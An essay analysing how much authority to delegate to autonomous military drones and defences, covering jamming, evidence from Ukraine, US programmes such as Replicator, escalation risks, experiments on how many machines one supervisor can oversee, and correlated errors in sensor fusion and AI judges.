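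In the Defense Innovation Unit's *DIU and DAWG Launch Autonomous Vehicle Orchestrator Prize Challenge* (2026), Lieutenant General Frank Donovan, as head of the Pentagon's Defense Autonomous Warfare Group, said he wanted forces to act "at increased speed and tempo". He also called the human "the ethical decision maker", who must always understand what the system is doing and why. Both aims are reasonable, but they conflict once a drone loses contact, because nobody can then follow what it is doing.

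Developers are keen to sell software that keeps working when links fail. Next Gen Defense quotes a claim that Fury Orchestrator, a product of the US company Scout AI, can run mixed fleets with one layer of software and "work in degraded comms". In the company's footage, the system confirms a person's orders and sends out ground vehicles, which launch drones to find the target. One drone then attacks while another watches. The footage is promotional, so it is poor evidence of how the software would perform under real jamming.

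The roboticist Ronald Arkin has argued since the 2000s that machines might eventually follow the law of war better than soldiers do. A robot doesn't have to protect its own life, so it can hold fire when unsure. Visser (2026), in *Autonomy and the Future of Australian Air Power*, describes the criticism that humans "are too slow, may make mistakes, and might lose", but concludes that a person should still make the final decision.

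### How much jamming justifies

When a weapon loses its link, it can finish an attack that a person has already approved, break off, or look for a new target. The risk of jamming is a strong argument for letting it finish an approved attack, but a much weaker one for letting it look for a new target.

Visser imagines two F-35 jets sent to strike a fortified building with long-range missiles. They lose contact with headquarters, so the pilots weigh their fuel, the threats and the danger to bystanders, and decide to continue. After release, each missile refines its own route and aim point. People have still chosen the target and judged the risks, and the missile would not count as an autonomous weapon even under the ICRC's definition.

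Jamming also affects some links more than others. The base's fixed sensors and interceptor launchers can run on buried cables, so a supervisor could approve a launch even if every radio in the harbour were jammed. The patrol drones and boats are more exposed. Cables can be an alternative to delegation for moving machines too. Visser mentions fleets of drones in Ukraine that trail fibre-optic cables. A radio jammer can't cut these drones off from their pilots, though the cable limits where each drone can go and could easily tangle in a large group.

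The argument also depends on the machine's sensors still working. Visser lists "reliable sensors" and degraded communications among the assumptions behind autonomous air power. An enemy who jams the radio links may well also jam radars and satellite navigation, or use smoke to block the cameras. The machine would then have the most freedom when its record from clear nights was least relevant.

Automatically giving a machine more authority when it loses its link creates a worse problem. An enemy could turn on the base's automatic mode by jamming the link, then send a harmless drone over the fence to see how the base responds. The rule that only the supervisor may raise a machine's level should therefore also apply when links fail. The supervisor should grant any extra authority in advance, for a stated period and area.

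### What Ukraine has automated

The usual evidence for this view comes from the war in Ukraine, and much of it concerns last-stage guidance. A pilot flies a small attack drone by watching its video, but the signal often breaks up close to the target because of jamming or because the ground blocks it. With last-stage guidance, the pilot marks the target while the picture is still good, and software on the drone follows that part of the image and steers the rest of the way.

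In a March 2025 report for the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington research institute, Kateryna Bondar estimated that autonomous navigation raised the share of drones that hit their targets from 10–20 per cent to around 70–80 per cent. These figures come from people involved in the war, not from a controlled trial, and crews may save the better drones for easier targets. But even half that improvement would matter greatly to an army short of drones and pilots.

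This is the best evidence that a small amount of delegation can defeat jamming, but it is weak evidence for letting machines choose targets, because the pilot still chooses them. The pilot gives up the chance to change course in the last seconds if a child runs into view or the software drifts onto a different vehicle.

Group control takes delegation further. The Wall Street Journal reported in September 2025 that Ukrainian forces were using software from a local company, Swarmer, to coordinate attacks, typically with three drones and sometimes with as many as eight. People picked the target and left the drones to coordinate the attack and its timing with one another. These groups were far smaller than the swarms of hundreds in company presentations.

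Visser describes two other Ukrainian systems. One is a ground robot with a heavy machine gun that helped hold back Russian troops for several months. It kept soldiers out of danger, which mattered because Ukraine has fewer of them than Russia, but a person operated it remotely throughout. Supporters of delegation often treat protecting soldiers and needing fewer operators as the same benefit. An uncrewed gun saves lives whether or not it can fire by itself, but it doesn't ease a shortage of operators if it needs its own.

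The other is Sky Sentinel, an anti-drone system that automates nearly all the work before the shot, including finding and tracking targets and working out how to hit them. It has shot down Shaheds, the long-range attack drones that Russia launches at Ukrainian cities, and in some cases cruise missiles. Visser adds that the defence industry sees autonomous programming as the next step for armed robots and that Ukraine may already be using some. That claim is too vague to count as a report of machines choosing their own targets.

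### Automatic defences and the need for speed

Navies accepted automatic fire long before the current interest in AI. The US Navy has used Phalanx, a radar-guided gun, since 1980. Once the crew switches on automatic mode, the gun can detect an incoming missile, track it and fire without an order for each burst.

But defending a ship with Phalanx is easier than defending a harbour against drones. Phalanx has a short range, and few harmless objects fly straight at a warship at the speed of a missile. The drones over a harbour are much harder to tell apart. Defences against faster targets have also made fatal mistakes. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, Patriot missile batteries misidentified two friendly aircraft, a British Tornado and an American F/A-18, as missiles and shot them down, killing three airmen. So the precedent supports automatic fire where few harmless objects resemble hostile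 ones, but gives much less support for automatic use of the interceptors over the fuel store.

The claim that the faster side wins is also only partly right. If building a track takes two minutes and a person takes ten seconds to approve the launch, removing the approval step saves less than a tenth of the time. The person becomes the bottleneck when many targets arrive together, and even then a supervisor might approve firing on a whole wave of attackers at once instead of approving twenty shots separately.

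Firing faster can also be a mistake. An attacker who learns that a base shoots at anything of a certain shape can send cheap decoys until the interceptors run out. Software can learn to recognise decoys only if somebody has foreseen them or the software can change its own rules, which would make it harder to predict. Visser thinks human unpredictability is an advantage because it can disrupt an enemy's plans.

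It is hard to know how much adversaries delegate. Bajak (2023) reported for the Associated Press, in *Pentagon's 'Replicator' gambit may speed decisions on lethal autonomy*, that China, Russia, Iran, India and Pakistan had not signed a US-led pledge on the responsible military use of AI. This is a reason to doubt they will show restraint, but it doesn't establish that their machines already fire without approval. If every government assumes the worst about its rivals, they may all delegate more than any of them wanted.

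### Whether machines make fewer mistakes

Arkin's hope is plausible for some kinds of mistake. People miss things when they are tired and shoot too soon when they are frightened. Software does not get tired or frightened, but it can make the same mistake every time it detects the same unfamiliar object. A group of guards would probably disagree about the object, and one of them might ask for a second look.

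The comparison should also include the total number of wrong launches, not just the error rate per decision. Suppose 2 per cent of the launches that guards approve are wrong, compared with 1 per cent of the machine's. If delegation lets the base launch ten times as often, it will make five times as many wrong launches. That might be acceptable during a mass attack, when each missed drone could kill someone, but it would be hard to defend on a quiet night when most of the extra launches were at gulls and lost hobby drones.

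With so little evidence either way, the claim that machines make fewer mistakes should be tested before it is used as a reason to skip the approval.

### Replicator and the argument from numbers

The United States has put the most money behind the argument from numbers. In August 2023 the deputy defense secretary, Kathleen Hicks, announced Replicator, a programme to counter China with machines that were "small, smart, cheap, and many". It aimed to field multiple thousands within 18 to 24 months. According to Bajak, experts expected faster data processing and communication between machines to push people into supervisory roles, especially if armed drones flew in swarms.

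The programme missed its target. DefenseScoop (2025) cited current and former officials who put deliveries in the hundreds by the August 2025 deadline. The Washington Times (2025) reported that the exact number is classified and that supporters say Replicator succeeded in changing how the Pentagon buys technology. *Former Replicator-1 chief says 'mission accomplished' amid mass drone fielding deadline* (Maher, 2025) reports that T.S. Allen, the programme's former director, said the goal had been on track when he left a few months earlier.

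The reasons for the shortfall matter more to delegation than its size. Responsible Statecraft summarised Wall Street Journal reporting that some of the chosen systems were unreliable, too expensive or too slow to make, and others were unfinished or existed only as concepts. The Pentagon also struggled to find software that could command large numbers of different drones. A force gains little from owning thousands of machines it can't coordinate, and giving those machines more authority would not have fixed their faults.

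In late 2025 the Pentagon dissolved Replicator into the Defense Autonomous Warfare Group (Defense One, 2026). The group received $225.9 million for the 2026 fiscal year, and the White House asked for up to $54.6 billion for 2027, about 240 times as much. DefenseScoop (2026) reported in April 2026 that officials had been "tight-lipped" about the group's progress. Most of the requested money depended on reconciliation, which lets a budget bill pass the Senate by a simple majority (Breaking Defense, 2026). In October, Hegseth was still asking for $50 billion for mass drone production through reconciliation (Oliverio, 2026).

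Deliveries grew in 2026. The Pentagon said in November that it had sent more than 25,000 systems to US Central Command, which covers the Middle East. They cost about $782 million, or roughly $31,000 each. Newsroom America's *Pentagon Unit Delivers Over 25,000 Drones and Counter-Drone Systems to CENTCOM* (2026) lists more than 24,000 counter-drone systems, over 1,300 one-way attack drones, and more than 100 vessels that travel on or under the water. The Pentagon also plans to buy about 60,000 small drones from the top performers in a September contest, according to Harper's *Pentagon unveils top performers in latest 'Gauntlet' for Drone Dominance Program* (2026).

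These large numbers measure the amount of equipment, not how much it is allowed to do on its own. A "counter-drone system" might be a jammer that a soldier aims or a gun that aims itself. About 95 per cent of the Central Command deliveries were for defence against drones, where the case for automatic action is strongest because the targets carry no people and there may be little time to respond.

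### The new command and its software

On 30 September 2026 Hegseth announced the Autonomous Warfare Command, which is due to bring the military's scattered drone programmes under one four-star officer by 1 October 2027. In July he had put uncrewed systems under a single portfolio manager, as Williams (2026) reported in *Under new management*. The presidential order to rewrite the weapons directive is part of the same push for speed. In *U.S. creates new Autonomous Warfare Command*, Vincent (2026) reports that Hegseth took Ukraine's lesson to be the need for an organisation that can adapt quickly, with operators and companies revising equipment together, and not "that one type of drone wins wars".

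Fast adaptation makes it harder to use a machine's record to decide how much autonomy to give it. If engineers change a drone's software every few weeks, three hundred successful missions with the old version are weaker evidence about the new one. The command would also "fuse procurement with operations", so the same organisation would buy and use the machines. Its officers would want them in service quickly, which would give them good reasons to accept a short test.

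The Autonomous Warfare Command doesn't fully exist yet. Vincent (2026), in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*, reported that a memo of 30 November set a deadline of 7 January 2027 for nominating its first permanent commander. A new combatant command needs legislation, though according to the memo the defense secretary "can delegate available authorities as necessary" if Congress doesn't act. The approved mission statement covers building affordable uncrewed forces and "winning the cost exchange", but doesn't mention human judgment. Cancian (2026), in *Reshaping Defense*, expects all of Hegseth's new initiatives to face a long process.

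The Pentagon is also trying to solve the software problem that hampered Replicator. In January 2026 it opened a $100 million contest for an Autonomous Vehicle Orchestrator, software that would turn a commander's spoken, typed or touch-based instructions into orders for a mixed fleet. Companies compete in increasingly difficult rounds and drop out if they fail one. On 19 November the Pentagon announced that the programme had advanced and said it would publish the results when the contest ends, according to Newsroom America's *Pentagon Advances Software to Let One Operator Command Mixed Drone Fleets* (2026). Until then, outsiders can't tell how many vehicles one person has directed or how well.

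Donovan wanted commanders to state the effects they want, along with constraints and timing, in plain language instead of clicking through menus. Plain language is convenient but often ambiguous. If the supervisor says "keep everything away from the fuel store until dawn", the software has to decide whether "everything" includes a fishing boat and whether "keep away" includes shooting. Its interpretation then sets the operating limits. The orchestrator should show the supervisor that interpretation, as a marked area and a list of permitted actions, and wait for confirmation before sending any orders. Confirmation matters most for machines that may lose contact later, because nobody will be able to correct a misunderstanding after the link fails.

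### Limits set before launch

Supporters of wide delegation reasonably reject the charge that it gives up human control. A commander who sets a weapon's operating limits before launch has controlled it, even if nobody watches the strike. The ICRC's proposals rest on much the same idea, so the dispute is mostly about how tight the limits must be and who may loosen them.

A simple calculation shows why tightness matters. The expected number of harmless objects that a weapon mistakes for targets is roughly their number per square kilometre, times the area it searches, times the chance that it mistakes any one of them. Say there is one harmless drone for every two square kilometres, and the interceptor's software mistakes 1 per cent of them for attackers. Over a base of 2 square kilometres, the expected number of mistakes is 0.5 × 2 × 0.01 = 0.01 per mission, or one in a hundred missions. If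 the interceptor searches 200 square kilometres of coast, it makes one mistake per mission on average.

The software is equally accurate in both cases, and only the limits differ. Real drones aren't spread evenly, and more of them will enter the area the longer the mission lasts, so a long mission needs a smaller area to be as safe. But a commander could make this estimate before a shift, and would have to defend it if it went wrong. The chance that the link might fail would no longer be enough to justify letting the software act freely along the whole coast.

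For the base, this suggests a modest version of wide delegation. The supervisor could declare a mass attack and let the interceptors engage uncrewed drones inside the fence for ten minutes, with a fixed number of launches and no authority to engage boats or people. After that, they would again need the supervisor's approval to engage. Treaty supporters would still object, and the interceptors might hit a hobbyist's drone. But the disagreement would be over a small, specific risk that both sides could estimate.

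### Two automated forces facing each other

Uncrewed vehicles that obey their own side's limits can still start a fight when they meet another side's vehicles. Suppose two navies patrol the same strait with uncrewed boats. The first navy's boats jam anything that comes too close and return any fire. The second navy's boats treat jamming as an attack and fire warning shots. Each rule looks defensive, but together they can turn a navigation error into a gunfight. Both navies may have tested their own boats thoroughly, but neither could have tested how the two sets of rules interact, because each keeps its software secret.

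Such an exchange grows if each response is stronger than the last and fades if each is weaker. If each is 20 per cent stronger, the tenth response is about six times as strong as the original act (1.2¹⁰ ≈ 6.2), and if each is 20 per cent weaker, it is about a tenth as strong. Ten responses take less than a minute when machines respond every five seconds, but five hours when staffs take half an hour each time, which leaves time for somebody to telephone the other side.

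A pause of that kind mattered in June 2019, when Iran shot down a US surveillance drone. President Trump approved strikes in return and then cancelled them, saying that the expected deaths were out of proportion to the loss of an uncrewed aircraft. He could not have made that judgement if return fire had been automatic.

*Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines* (2020), by Yuna Huh Wong and colleagues, describes a RAND Corporation war game in which the speed of autonomous systems led to escalation that the players had not intended. One war game can't show how likely this is in a real crisis. Defenders of delegation can also point out that governments may react more calmly to losing machines than to losing crews, as Trump did, but a calm reaction depends on a person getting to decide before the next shot.

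The risk of escalation is much smaller if automatic systems may only stop incoming attacks. An interceptor that destroys a drone over the fuel store ends that exchange, but it would start another if it went on to attack the boat that launched the drone. Jamming and mass attacks are good reasons to automate the defence, but the boat will usually still be there in ten minutes, so a person can decide what to do about it.

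## How many machines one person can supervise

Three of the four views depend on a supervisor who can keep up. A treaty rule that somebody must be able to switch a weapon off in time, a commander's use of "operator-supervised" weapons, and a drone that returns hard decisions to a person all require someone with attention to spare. Only the fourth view, which supports wide delegation, can do without such a supervisor for a while. At the hypothetical naval base, one person supervises twelve drones and boats, as well as the interceptors and fixed sensors.

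Under US civil aviation rules, one person may fly only one small drone at a time without a waiver, as *GURU* (2026) explains in a chapter on supervising teams of aircraft. That limit suits someone steering by hand, but a supervisor who only sets goals and deals with problems should be able to manage more. Researchers use the term "fan-out" for the number of machines one person can supervise without performance falling.

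### The standard estimate

The usual estimate needs two measurements. Neglect time is how long a machine can work alone before its performance drops too far, and Olsen and Goodrich, in *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions*, used it as a measure of a robot's autonomy. Interaction time is how long a person needs to put the machine right again. The formula is:

fan-out = neglect time / interaction time + 1

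Suppose each drone at the base can work alone for 120 seconds and then needs 20 seconds of the supervisor's attention. After helping one drone, the supervisor has time to help 120 / 20 = 6 others before the first needs help again, which makes 7 drones in all. Olsen and Wood point out in *Fan-out* that a designer can raise this number by making the drones more independent or by shortening each interaction.

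Each drone takes up 20 seconds of the supervisor's time in every 140, so one person can supervise at most seven, and would be busy for the whole shift. *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs* (Cummings and Mitchell, 2008) cites several studies in which operators did significantly worse once they were busy more than 70 per cent of the time. Five drones would keep the supervisor busy 71 per cent of the time and four drones 57 per cent, so a careful designer would stop at four. To give one person all twelve drones and boats and stay within 70 per cent, the base would need vehicles that can work alone for more than five minutes.

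The formula also treats the machines as identical and independent, but machines in a network are not. When the central module sends one drone to look at the unlit boat, the neighbouring drones have to cover the gap, and one of them may need help sooner as a result.

### What waiting does to the number

A machine that needs help doesn't always get it at once. The supervisor may be busy with another machine, or may not have noticed the problem. Cummings and Mitchell added this waiting time to the formula:

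fan-out = neglect time / (interaction time + waiting time) + 1

If three drones raise an alarm at the same time and each needs 20 seconds of the operator's attention, the first waits 0 seconds, the second 20 and the third 40, for an average wait of 20 seconds. Adding this wait to the 20 seconds of attention lowers the estimate from 7 drones to 120 / 40 + 1 = 4.

| Drones that need help at once | Average wait | Estimated fan-out |
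|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 seconds | 7 |
| 3 | 20 seconds | 4 |
| 5 | 40 seconds | 3 |
| 7 | 60 seconds | 2.5 |

Alarms arrive together during an attack, so the base can supervise the fewest machines when it needs them most. An average also doesn't show how long the longest decisions take. If the supervisor spends three minutes deciding whether a fisherman is aboard the unlit boat, every other drone will have used up its 120 seconds and be waiting for the supervisor.

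To measure how much waiting happens, Cummings and Mitchell had 12 people, most of them officers or officer cadets, each supervise four simulated aircraft sent to destroy air defences. After at least 90 minutes of training, each person did two half-hour sessions, one with 7 unexpected changes to the plan and one with 13. Each group of three used a different version of the software, ranging from a plain table of times to a version that armed and fired by itself unless the operator vetoed the action within 30 seconds.

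Queues caused less of the waiting than operators' failure to notice that an aircraft needed them, which accounted for 63 per cent of it in the easier session and 72 per cent in the harder one. Operators left aircraft circling for no reason or let them fly into a threat. Including waiting time reduced the predicted fan-out for the harder session by 36 per cent with the veto version of the software and by up to 67 per cent with the other versions.

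One version of the software, which highlighted upcoming busy periods in the schedule and recommended changes, made matters worse. Operators became absorbed in perfecting the schedule and lost track of the aircraft. Cummings and Mitchell concluded that these operators weren't effectively controlling even the four aircraft they had.

Each version was tested with three people, so the exact percentages deserve little weight. The researchers also assumed that operators had missed a problem if they were doing nothing about it, so they may have counted some who were looking at the problem and thinking. The main finding is still believable because it fits the results of later experiments.

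### Experiments from 2025 and 2026

The time a machine can safely be left alone differs from the time a supervisor will leave it alone. Perkins, Johnson and colleagues (2025), in *Fan-Out Revisited*, separated the two and found that both of the most common fan-out models overestimated how many machines one person can supervise. The robot's capabilities set an upper limit on that number, and the less accurately a person judges those capabilities, the further below the limit they fall.

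Calibrated trust affects how many machines a person can supervise as well as how safely. In the older formula, both too little and too much trust lower the number. A nervous supervisor who checks each drone every 40 seconds, when it could run unattended for 120, can handle only 40 / 20 + 1 = 3 drones. An overconfident supervisor who leaves each drone for 240 seconds makes it wait 120 seconds for help, which lowers the estimate to 120 / (120 + 20) + 1, or just under 2.

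*FleetScape* (Xu, Garcia and colleagues, 2026) tested six professional drone pilots with up to 15 simulated drones inspecting buildings. The pilots wore headsets that showed the site as a three-dimensional miniature. The study measured situation awareness, which means noticing what matters, understanding it, and anticipating what will happen next. Pilots maintained it with 5 to 10 drones, but with more they stopped following the fleet and reacted to alerts instead. Six pilots is a very small sample. But they were experienced, their interface was built for the job, and the simulated site was stable and carefully planned, unlike a harbour under attack, so 5 to 10 is, if anything, a generous estimate for the base.

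When a pilot selected a drone, an early version of the display automatically zoomed in on it and followed it. This was quick, but pilots complained that they lost sight of the rest of the mission, so the designers made the movement gentler.

The number of machines can also change suddenly, when some fail or others arrive. In *Effects of Swarm Size Variability on Operator Workload*, Hunt, Landowska and colleagues (2026) showed 34 people seven-second clips of 4 to 24 simulated drones in four colours. One drone vanished partway through each clip, and participants had to name its colour and rate their mental workload. Adding or removing two drones between clips made little difference to accuracy. Accuracy fell when the number rose by eight or more, and improved when the number dropped by eight or more. After a small reduction, people generally reported at least as much workload as when the previous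 clip had shown the same number of drones, as if they hadn't fully recovered from the larger group.

The researchers suggest easing operators in with small increases. That is sensible for a planned change of shift, but an attacker could send twenty drones across the shore at once. Hunt and colleagues acknowledge that software can also spot a vanished drone, and that supervisors spend more of their time assigning tasks and solving new problems. They consider it impractical to name one group size for every task.

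Better alerts can help somewhat. In *Human Situational Awareness and Workload during Heterogeneous Autonomous Vehicle Hazard Monitoring* (2026), people watched autonomous ground and air vehicles for rare hazards. Their awareness scores were higher with touch signals, alone or combined with visual ones, than with visual signals alone, and their workload didn't rise. Participants rated their own awareness, however, and a supervisor can feel well informed but still miss something important.

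### One commander and a hundred vehicles

The number claimed for OFFSET (OFFensive Swarm-Enabled Tactics), a programme of DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, is far higher than any of these. Adams, Hamell and Walker (2023) answer "Yes!" to the question in their title, *Can A Single Human Supervise A Swarm of 100 Heterogeneous Robots?* Their evidence comes from the programme's last field exercise, held in November 2021 at an army training town in Fort Campbell, where small drones and ground robots searched buildings and looked for a "high-value target".

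The commander wore a virtual-reality headset and saw the town as a model on a table. Before each mission the team wrote a plan in phases, which the commander could start with a few gestures. The commander then issued "tactics", such as an order to survey a building, and software could choose which vehicles carried them out. The vehicles planned their own routes, tried to resolve traffic jams themselves and flew home when their batteries ran low. The commander's job was much closer to calling the plays described earlier than to flying a drone.

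To measure workload, the researchers recorded heart rate, breathing, posture, speech and noise. Neural networks turned these into estimates of mental, physical, speech and hearing load, which the researchers combined into one score every five seconds. A score of 60 or more counted as overload. Across 12 shifts, 377 of 12,181 usable scores (about 3 per cent) reached that level.

Workload was at times well above the average. On 16 November, with distinguished visitors watching, the commander had to get as many vehicles moving as possible, and 16 per cent of scores in the first 35 minutes were in overload. The longest unbroken spell of overload came a day later and lasted 4 minutes 15 seconds. It was mainly due to repeated failures of the mobile network, not the number of vehicles. The commander was trying to issue orders that didn't go through while the team restarted the system with 30 simulated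 vehicles.

It is hard to say how far to trust the 3 per cent figure. The eye tracker didn't fit with the headset, so the researchers estimated visual load using an average from a model of a different task, supervising one aircraft. That average doesn't rise when the commander is searching a crowded display, so the score probably misses some peaks. Stress also raises heart rate and breathing, which made physical load look higher than it was. These errors have opposite effects on the score, and nobody knows which is larger.

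On the day of the visit, the commander had 91 real vehicles and later 30 simulated ones, and used 103 different vehicles over the shift. Drone batteries lasted only 10 to 20 minutes, so the number active at once may have been well below 100. The largest real group, 140 vehicles, had two commanders. Because of rain, four of the twelve measured shifts took place in a hotel conference room with only simulated vehicles.

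The commander also had help from people who watched for safety, changed batteries and ran the software that passed orders to the vehicles. *From Warfighting Needs to Robot Actuation* (2023) describes five roles on a second OFFSET team, including a swarm operator, a swarm health engineer and field support staff. That team's commander didn't send orders to the swarm directly. An armed force that planned for only one person per hundred robots would be badly short of people.

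Both commanders in the study had helped develop the system and used it for hours every week. Their remarks afterwards are at least as informative as the scores. One felt "red lined" when picking vehicles one by one. Otherwise, the software might have launched real drones near the safety crew when only simulated ones were supposed to fly. The same commander said "We were flying blind" about a period when position reports were at least half a minute old.

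The exercise differed most from the naval base in what the commander had to judge. Printed tags stood in for enemies, bystanders and bombs, and the vehicles' cameras could read them easily. Adams and colleagues say that a system that made more recognition errors, or showed how confident it was, might add to the workload. Live video would also add to it, and they had found video of little use because the pictures were poor and the links unreliable. The supervisor at the base needs live video to see whether somebody is aboard the boat. The study also measured how hard the commanders were working, not how many of the swarm's mistakes they caught. It is good evidence that one trained person can set a large group to work, but its support for the idea that one person can check what the group does is very weak.

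### Directing a group by its goals

A supervisor can run more machines by instructing them in groups, even if the individual machines are no more capable. If a group of five drones can work for 120 seconds after a single 20-second instruction, the supervisor can run seven groups, or 35 drones.

The saving applies only to instructions. Suppose each drone has a problem every ten minutes on average, and each problem takes the supervisor 20 seconds to handle. Thirty-five drones would then need 70 seconds of attention every minute, which is more than the supervisor has even without giving any instructions. So the number of drones one person can supervise depends more on how often individual drones need help than on how easily the person can command them as a group.

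In the three experiments in *A Predictive Model for Understanding and Enhancing Scalability of Human-Multi-Agent Teams* (Perkins, 2025), operators had to command machines by group to control large numbers of them, but this also left them less able to see what individual machines were doing and to direct them. At the base, a supervisor who orders "search the east harbour" may know that five drones are searching but not that one has drifted over the ferry terminal.

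Language models make instructions even easier to give. In *UAV-SwarmAgent* (2026), an operator types one sentence, for example that one of several houses may be on fire, and one to five drones go and look. The operator gets back the location of any incident and the supporting camera frames, which restore some of the lost detail. *An LLM-based Framework for Human-Swarm Teaming Cognition in Disaster Search and Rescue* (2025) reports that missions were 64.2 per cent shorter than when operators wrote code by hand, and that operators reported a lower workload. Writing code during a rescue is slow, so this comparison makes the language model look better than a comparison with a faster method would.

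*Melding LLM and temporal logic for reliable human-swarm collaboration in complex scenarios* (2026) measured heart rate and sweat in 18 volunteers as they directed a swarm through a language model. Strain stayed low while the plan ran by itself and rose when part of it failed and the volunteer had to step in and talk to the model again. Directing by goals removes much of the routine work, but the operator still has to handle failures after following the plan less closely.

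### Better until it fails

Researchers have studied this trade-off for decades in process control and aviation. A 2014 meta-analysis by Linda Onnasch and colleagues combined 18 experiments that each compared at least two degrees of automation. A higher degree meant the machine did more of a given function or took over a later one, such as choosing an action as well as analysing information. Because the experiments measured different things, the researchers ranked the results within each experiment and correlated the ranks with the degree of automation. A correlation of +1 means the measure always rose with more automation, and −1 means it always fell.

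| Measure | Experiments | Average correlation with degree of automation |
|---|---|---|
| Performance while the automation worked | 16 | +0.51 |
| Performance after it broke down and people took over | 9 | −0.34 |
| Workload people reported | 12 | −0.24 |
| Situation awareness | 11 | −0.29 |

More automation was associated with better performance in routine operation but worse performance when the automation failed. Onnasch and colleagues compare this to felling trees, where a taller tree falls further. The evidence is strongest for the improvement in routine performance. The correlation with awareness was barely statistically significant, and four of the eleven experiments found no effect on awareness.

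The trade-off looked sharpest when automation moved from analysing information to choosing what to do. In the six experiments that included this shift, the correlations were +0.68 for routine performance and −0.90 for performance after a breakdown. The second figure is weak evidence, because only two of the six experiments measured performance after a breakdown. If the pattern holds, it matters for the base's interceptors. The central module already proposes both the target and the interceptor, which counts as choosing what to do even though a person approves every launch.

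Jamieson and Skraaning doubt that experiments on levels of automation can predict performance in real control rooms, because they regard the behaviour of complex systems as essentially unpredictable. They would rather base design principles on observations of the complex settings themselves. Their doubt is reasonable, since students were the participants in all but four of the 18 experiments. It is a reason to test the base's own network before relying on it, but it doesn't justify assuming that a supervisor who has done little for three hours will take over smoothly.

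### What the four views can take from this

The loss of awareness gives supporters of binding rules strong evidence that having a supervisor present is not enough. It also creates a problem for the stricter version of the treaty. If a person must approve each use of force and really examine each case, an armed force will need many more people or have to use far fewer weapons at once. Some supporters would welcome that result, but they should say plainly that the stricter treaty would require it. The ICRC's demand for a person who can intervene in time seems to need a limit on how many machines that person supervises, which limits on area and duration don't provide.

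Those who trust commanders and official review can rightly say that no single limit on machines per supervisor would suit every mission. In almost every experiment, capacity depended on the task, the software and the person. That variation is also a problem for reviewing one weapon at a time. An interceptor that counts as operator-supervised when one person watches two of them may not qualify when that person watches twenty, along with a dozen patrol vehicles. To account for this, reviewers would have to approve a weapon for a stated number of machines per supervisor.

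The work by Perkins and colleagues is the best support for matching a machine's autonomy to the trust it has earned, since supervisors who judged their robots accurately could handle more of them. But supporters of variable autonomy tend to underrate how much more of the supervisor's time a machine takes up when it drops to a lower level. Fog or jamming could make every drone at the base drop within the same minute. A base that plans to reduce autonomy in bad conditions needs enough staff for those conditions or must bring some of the machines home.

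OFFSET is the most impressive demonstration for supporters of wide delegation. *GURU* describes another DARPA programme that supports their case, in which one commander supervised several cooperating aircraft, including in trials without communications or satellite navigation. These trials show that large groups can work with little supervision, but not that the groups chose correctly when a choice could kill somebody. If a supervisor can't keep up, that is as good a reason to use fewer machines as to give them more freedom.

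A trial could settle much of this by putting working guards, rather than the system's developers, through full night shifts in a realistic simulator of the base. The organisers would vary the number of vehicles, say 4, 12 and 36, and whether the supervisor approved actions, could veto them, or only set goals. They would plant errors, such as a fishing boat that the network labels an attack craft, and sometimes trigger several alarms at once or cut the links. They would mainly measure the share of wrong actions that supervisors stopped in time, along with the real attacks they let through and the correct actions they blocked. The staffing figure would include everyone who helped.

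The experiment would have to be large, because distinguishing a 90 per cent success rate from an 80 per cent one takes roughly 200 planted errors in each condition, or 1,800 across nine conditions. At four errors a shift, that would take 450 shifts, and more if the same few guards worked most of them. Four errors a shift is also far more than a real base would see and would keep guards unusually alert, so some shifts should contain no errors until the last hour. The Pentagon's contest for software that lets one operator command a mixed fleet could supply part of the answer, if the published results include the errors that operators missed.

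The case for small, closely supervised groups would be much weaker if guards caught as many errors with 36 vehicles as with 4. If they caught far fewer, nobody could honestly call the larger network supervised, and its owners would have to justify it as a machine acting alone within preset limits.

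## Whether trust in single agents adds up to trust in the network

A supervisor who can't check every machine has to rely on the machines to check each other. At the naval base, the central module compares the sensors' reports and raises an alert when enough of them agree. A supervisor who knows that every sensor passed its tests may conclude that when three agree, they are almost certainly right. That conclusion is safe only if the sensors tend to make mistakes at different times.

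### How a network merges reports

Many networks combine reports with Bayes' rule, which updates a probability as evidence comes in. Suppose one small boat in every thousand near the harbour is an attack craft. Each of three sensors flags 95 per cent of attack craft, but also 5 per cent of harmless boats. A sensor is therefore 0.95 / 0.05 = 19 times as likely to flag an attack craft as a harmless boat, so each flag multiplies the odds that the boat is an attack craft by 19. One flag raises the probability from 0.1 per cent to about 2 per cent, a second to 27 per cent, and a third to 87 per cent.

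Multiplying the odds lets a network reach a fairly confident judgement with mediocre sensors, which is why some SAPIENT sensors can usefully report at only 20 per cent confidence. But the method is valid only if the sensors' errors are independent, meaning that a mistake by one doesn't make a mistake by another more likely.

The network also has to avoid counting one sighting more than once, which can happen if a camera sends a report to two drones and both pass it on to the central module. Hallyburton and Pajic (2025) call this a rumour in *Security-Aware Sensor Fusion with MATE*. It is a particular risk in hierarchical networks, where reports pass through several modules.

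### The arithmetic of shared mistakes

If the three sensors' errors are independent, all three wrongly flag the same harmless boat with a probability of 0.05 × 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.000125, or once in 8,000 boats. If the sensors run the same recognition model, or their makers trained them on the same pictures, all three could wrongly flag, say, 1 per cent of harmless boats, which is 80 times as many. Engineers call it a common-cause failure when one fault makes several components fail together. Each sensor can still be wrong 5 per cent of the time, so testing them one by one would give the same results in both cases.

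With the shared weakness, three flags raise the probability of an attack to only 8 per cent. A central module that treated the flags as independent would display 87 per cent, and more than nine in ten of these three-flag alerts would be false.

It doesn't take a strong link between the sensors to do this. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, use a standard formula for the chance that two checkers make the same mistake:

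joint error = p₁p₂ + ρ √(p₁(1 − p₁)) √(p₂(1 − p₂))

Here p₁ and p₂ are the two error rates and ρ is the correlation between the errors, from 0 if they are unrelated to 1 if they always coincide. In the harbour example, ρ between any two sensors is only about 0.19. Gorbett and colleagues also show that the separate error rates are a poor guide to how often both checkers are wrong. Two checkers that are wrong 10 and 5 per cent of the time will both be wrong in 0.5 per cent of cases if their errors are independent, and in 5 per cent if the better one errs only when the other does.

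Researchers have measured such correlations mostly in language models, which differ greatly from harbour sensors but are easy to test in large numbers. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026), the average correlation between nine AI judges was 0.39. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, when independent errors would have produced fewer than one. The usual summary is the effective number of votes, n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ), which is about 2.2 for these judges. *SynthAVE* (2026) applies the same formula to 21 judges and gets 2.6.

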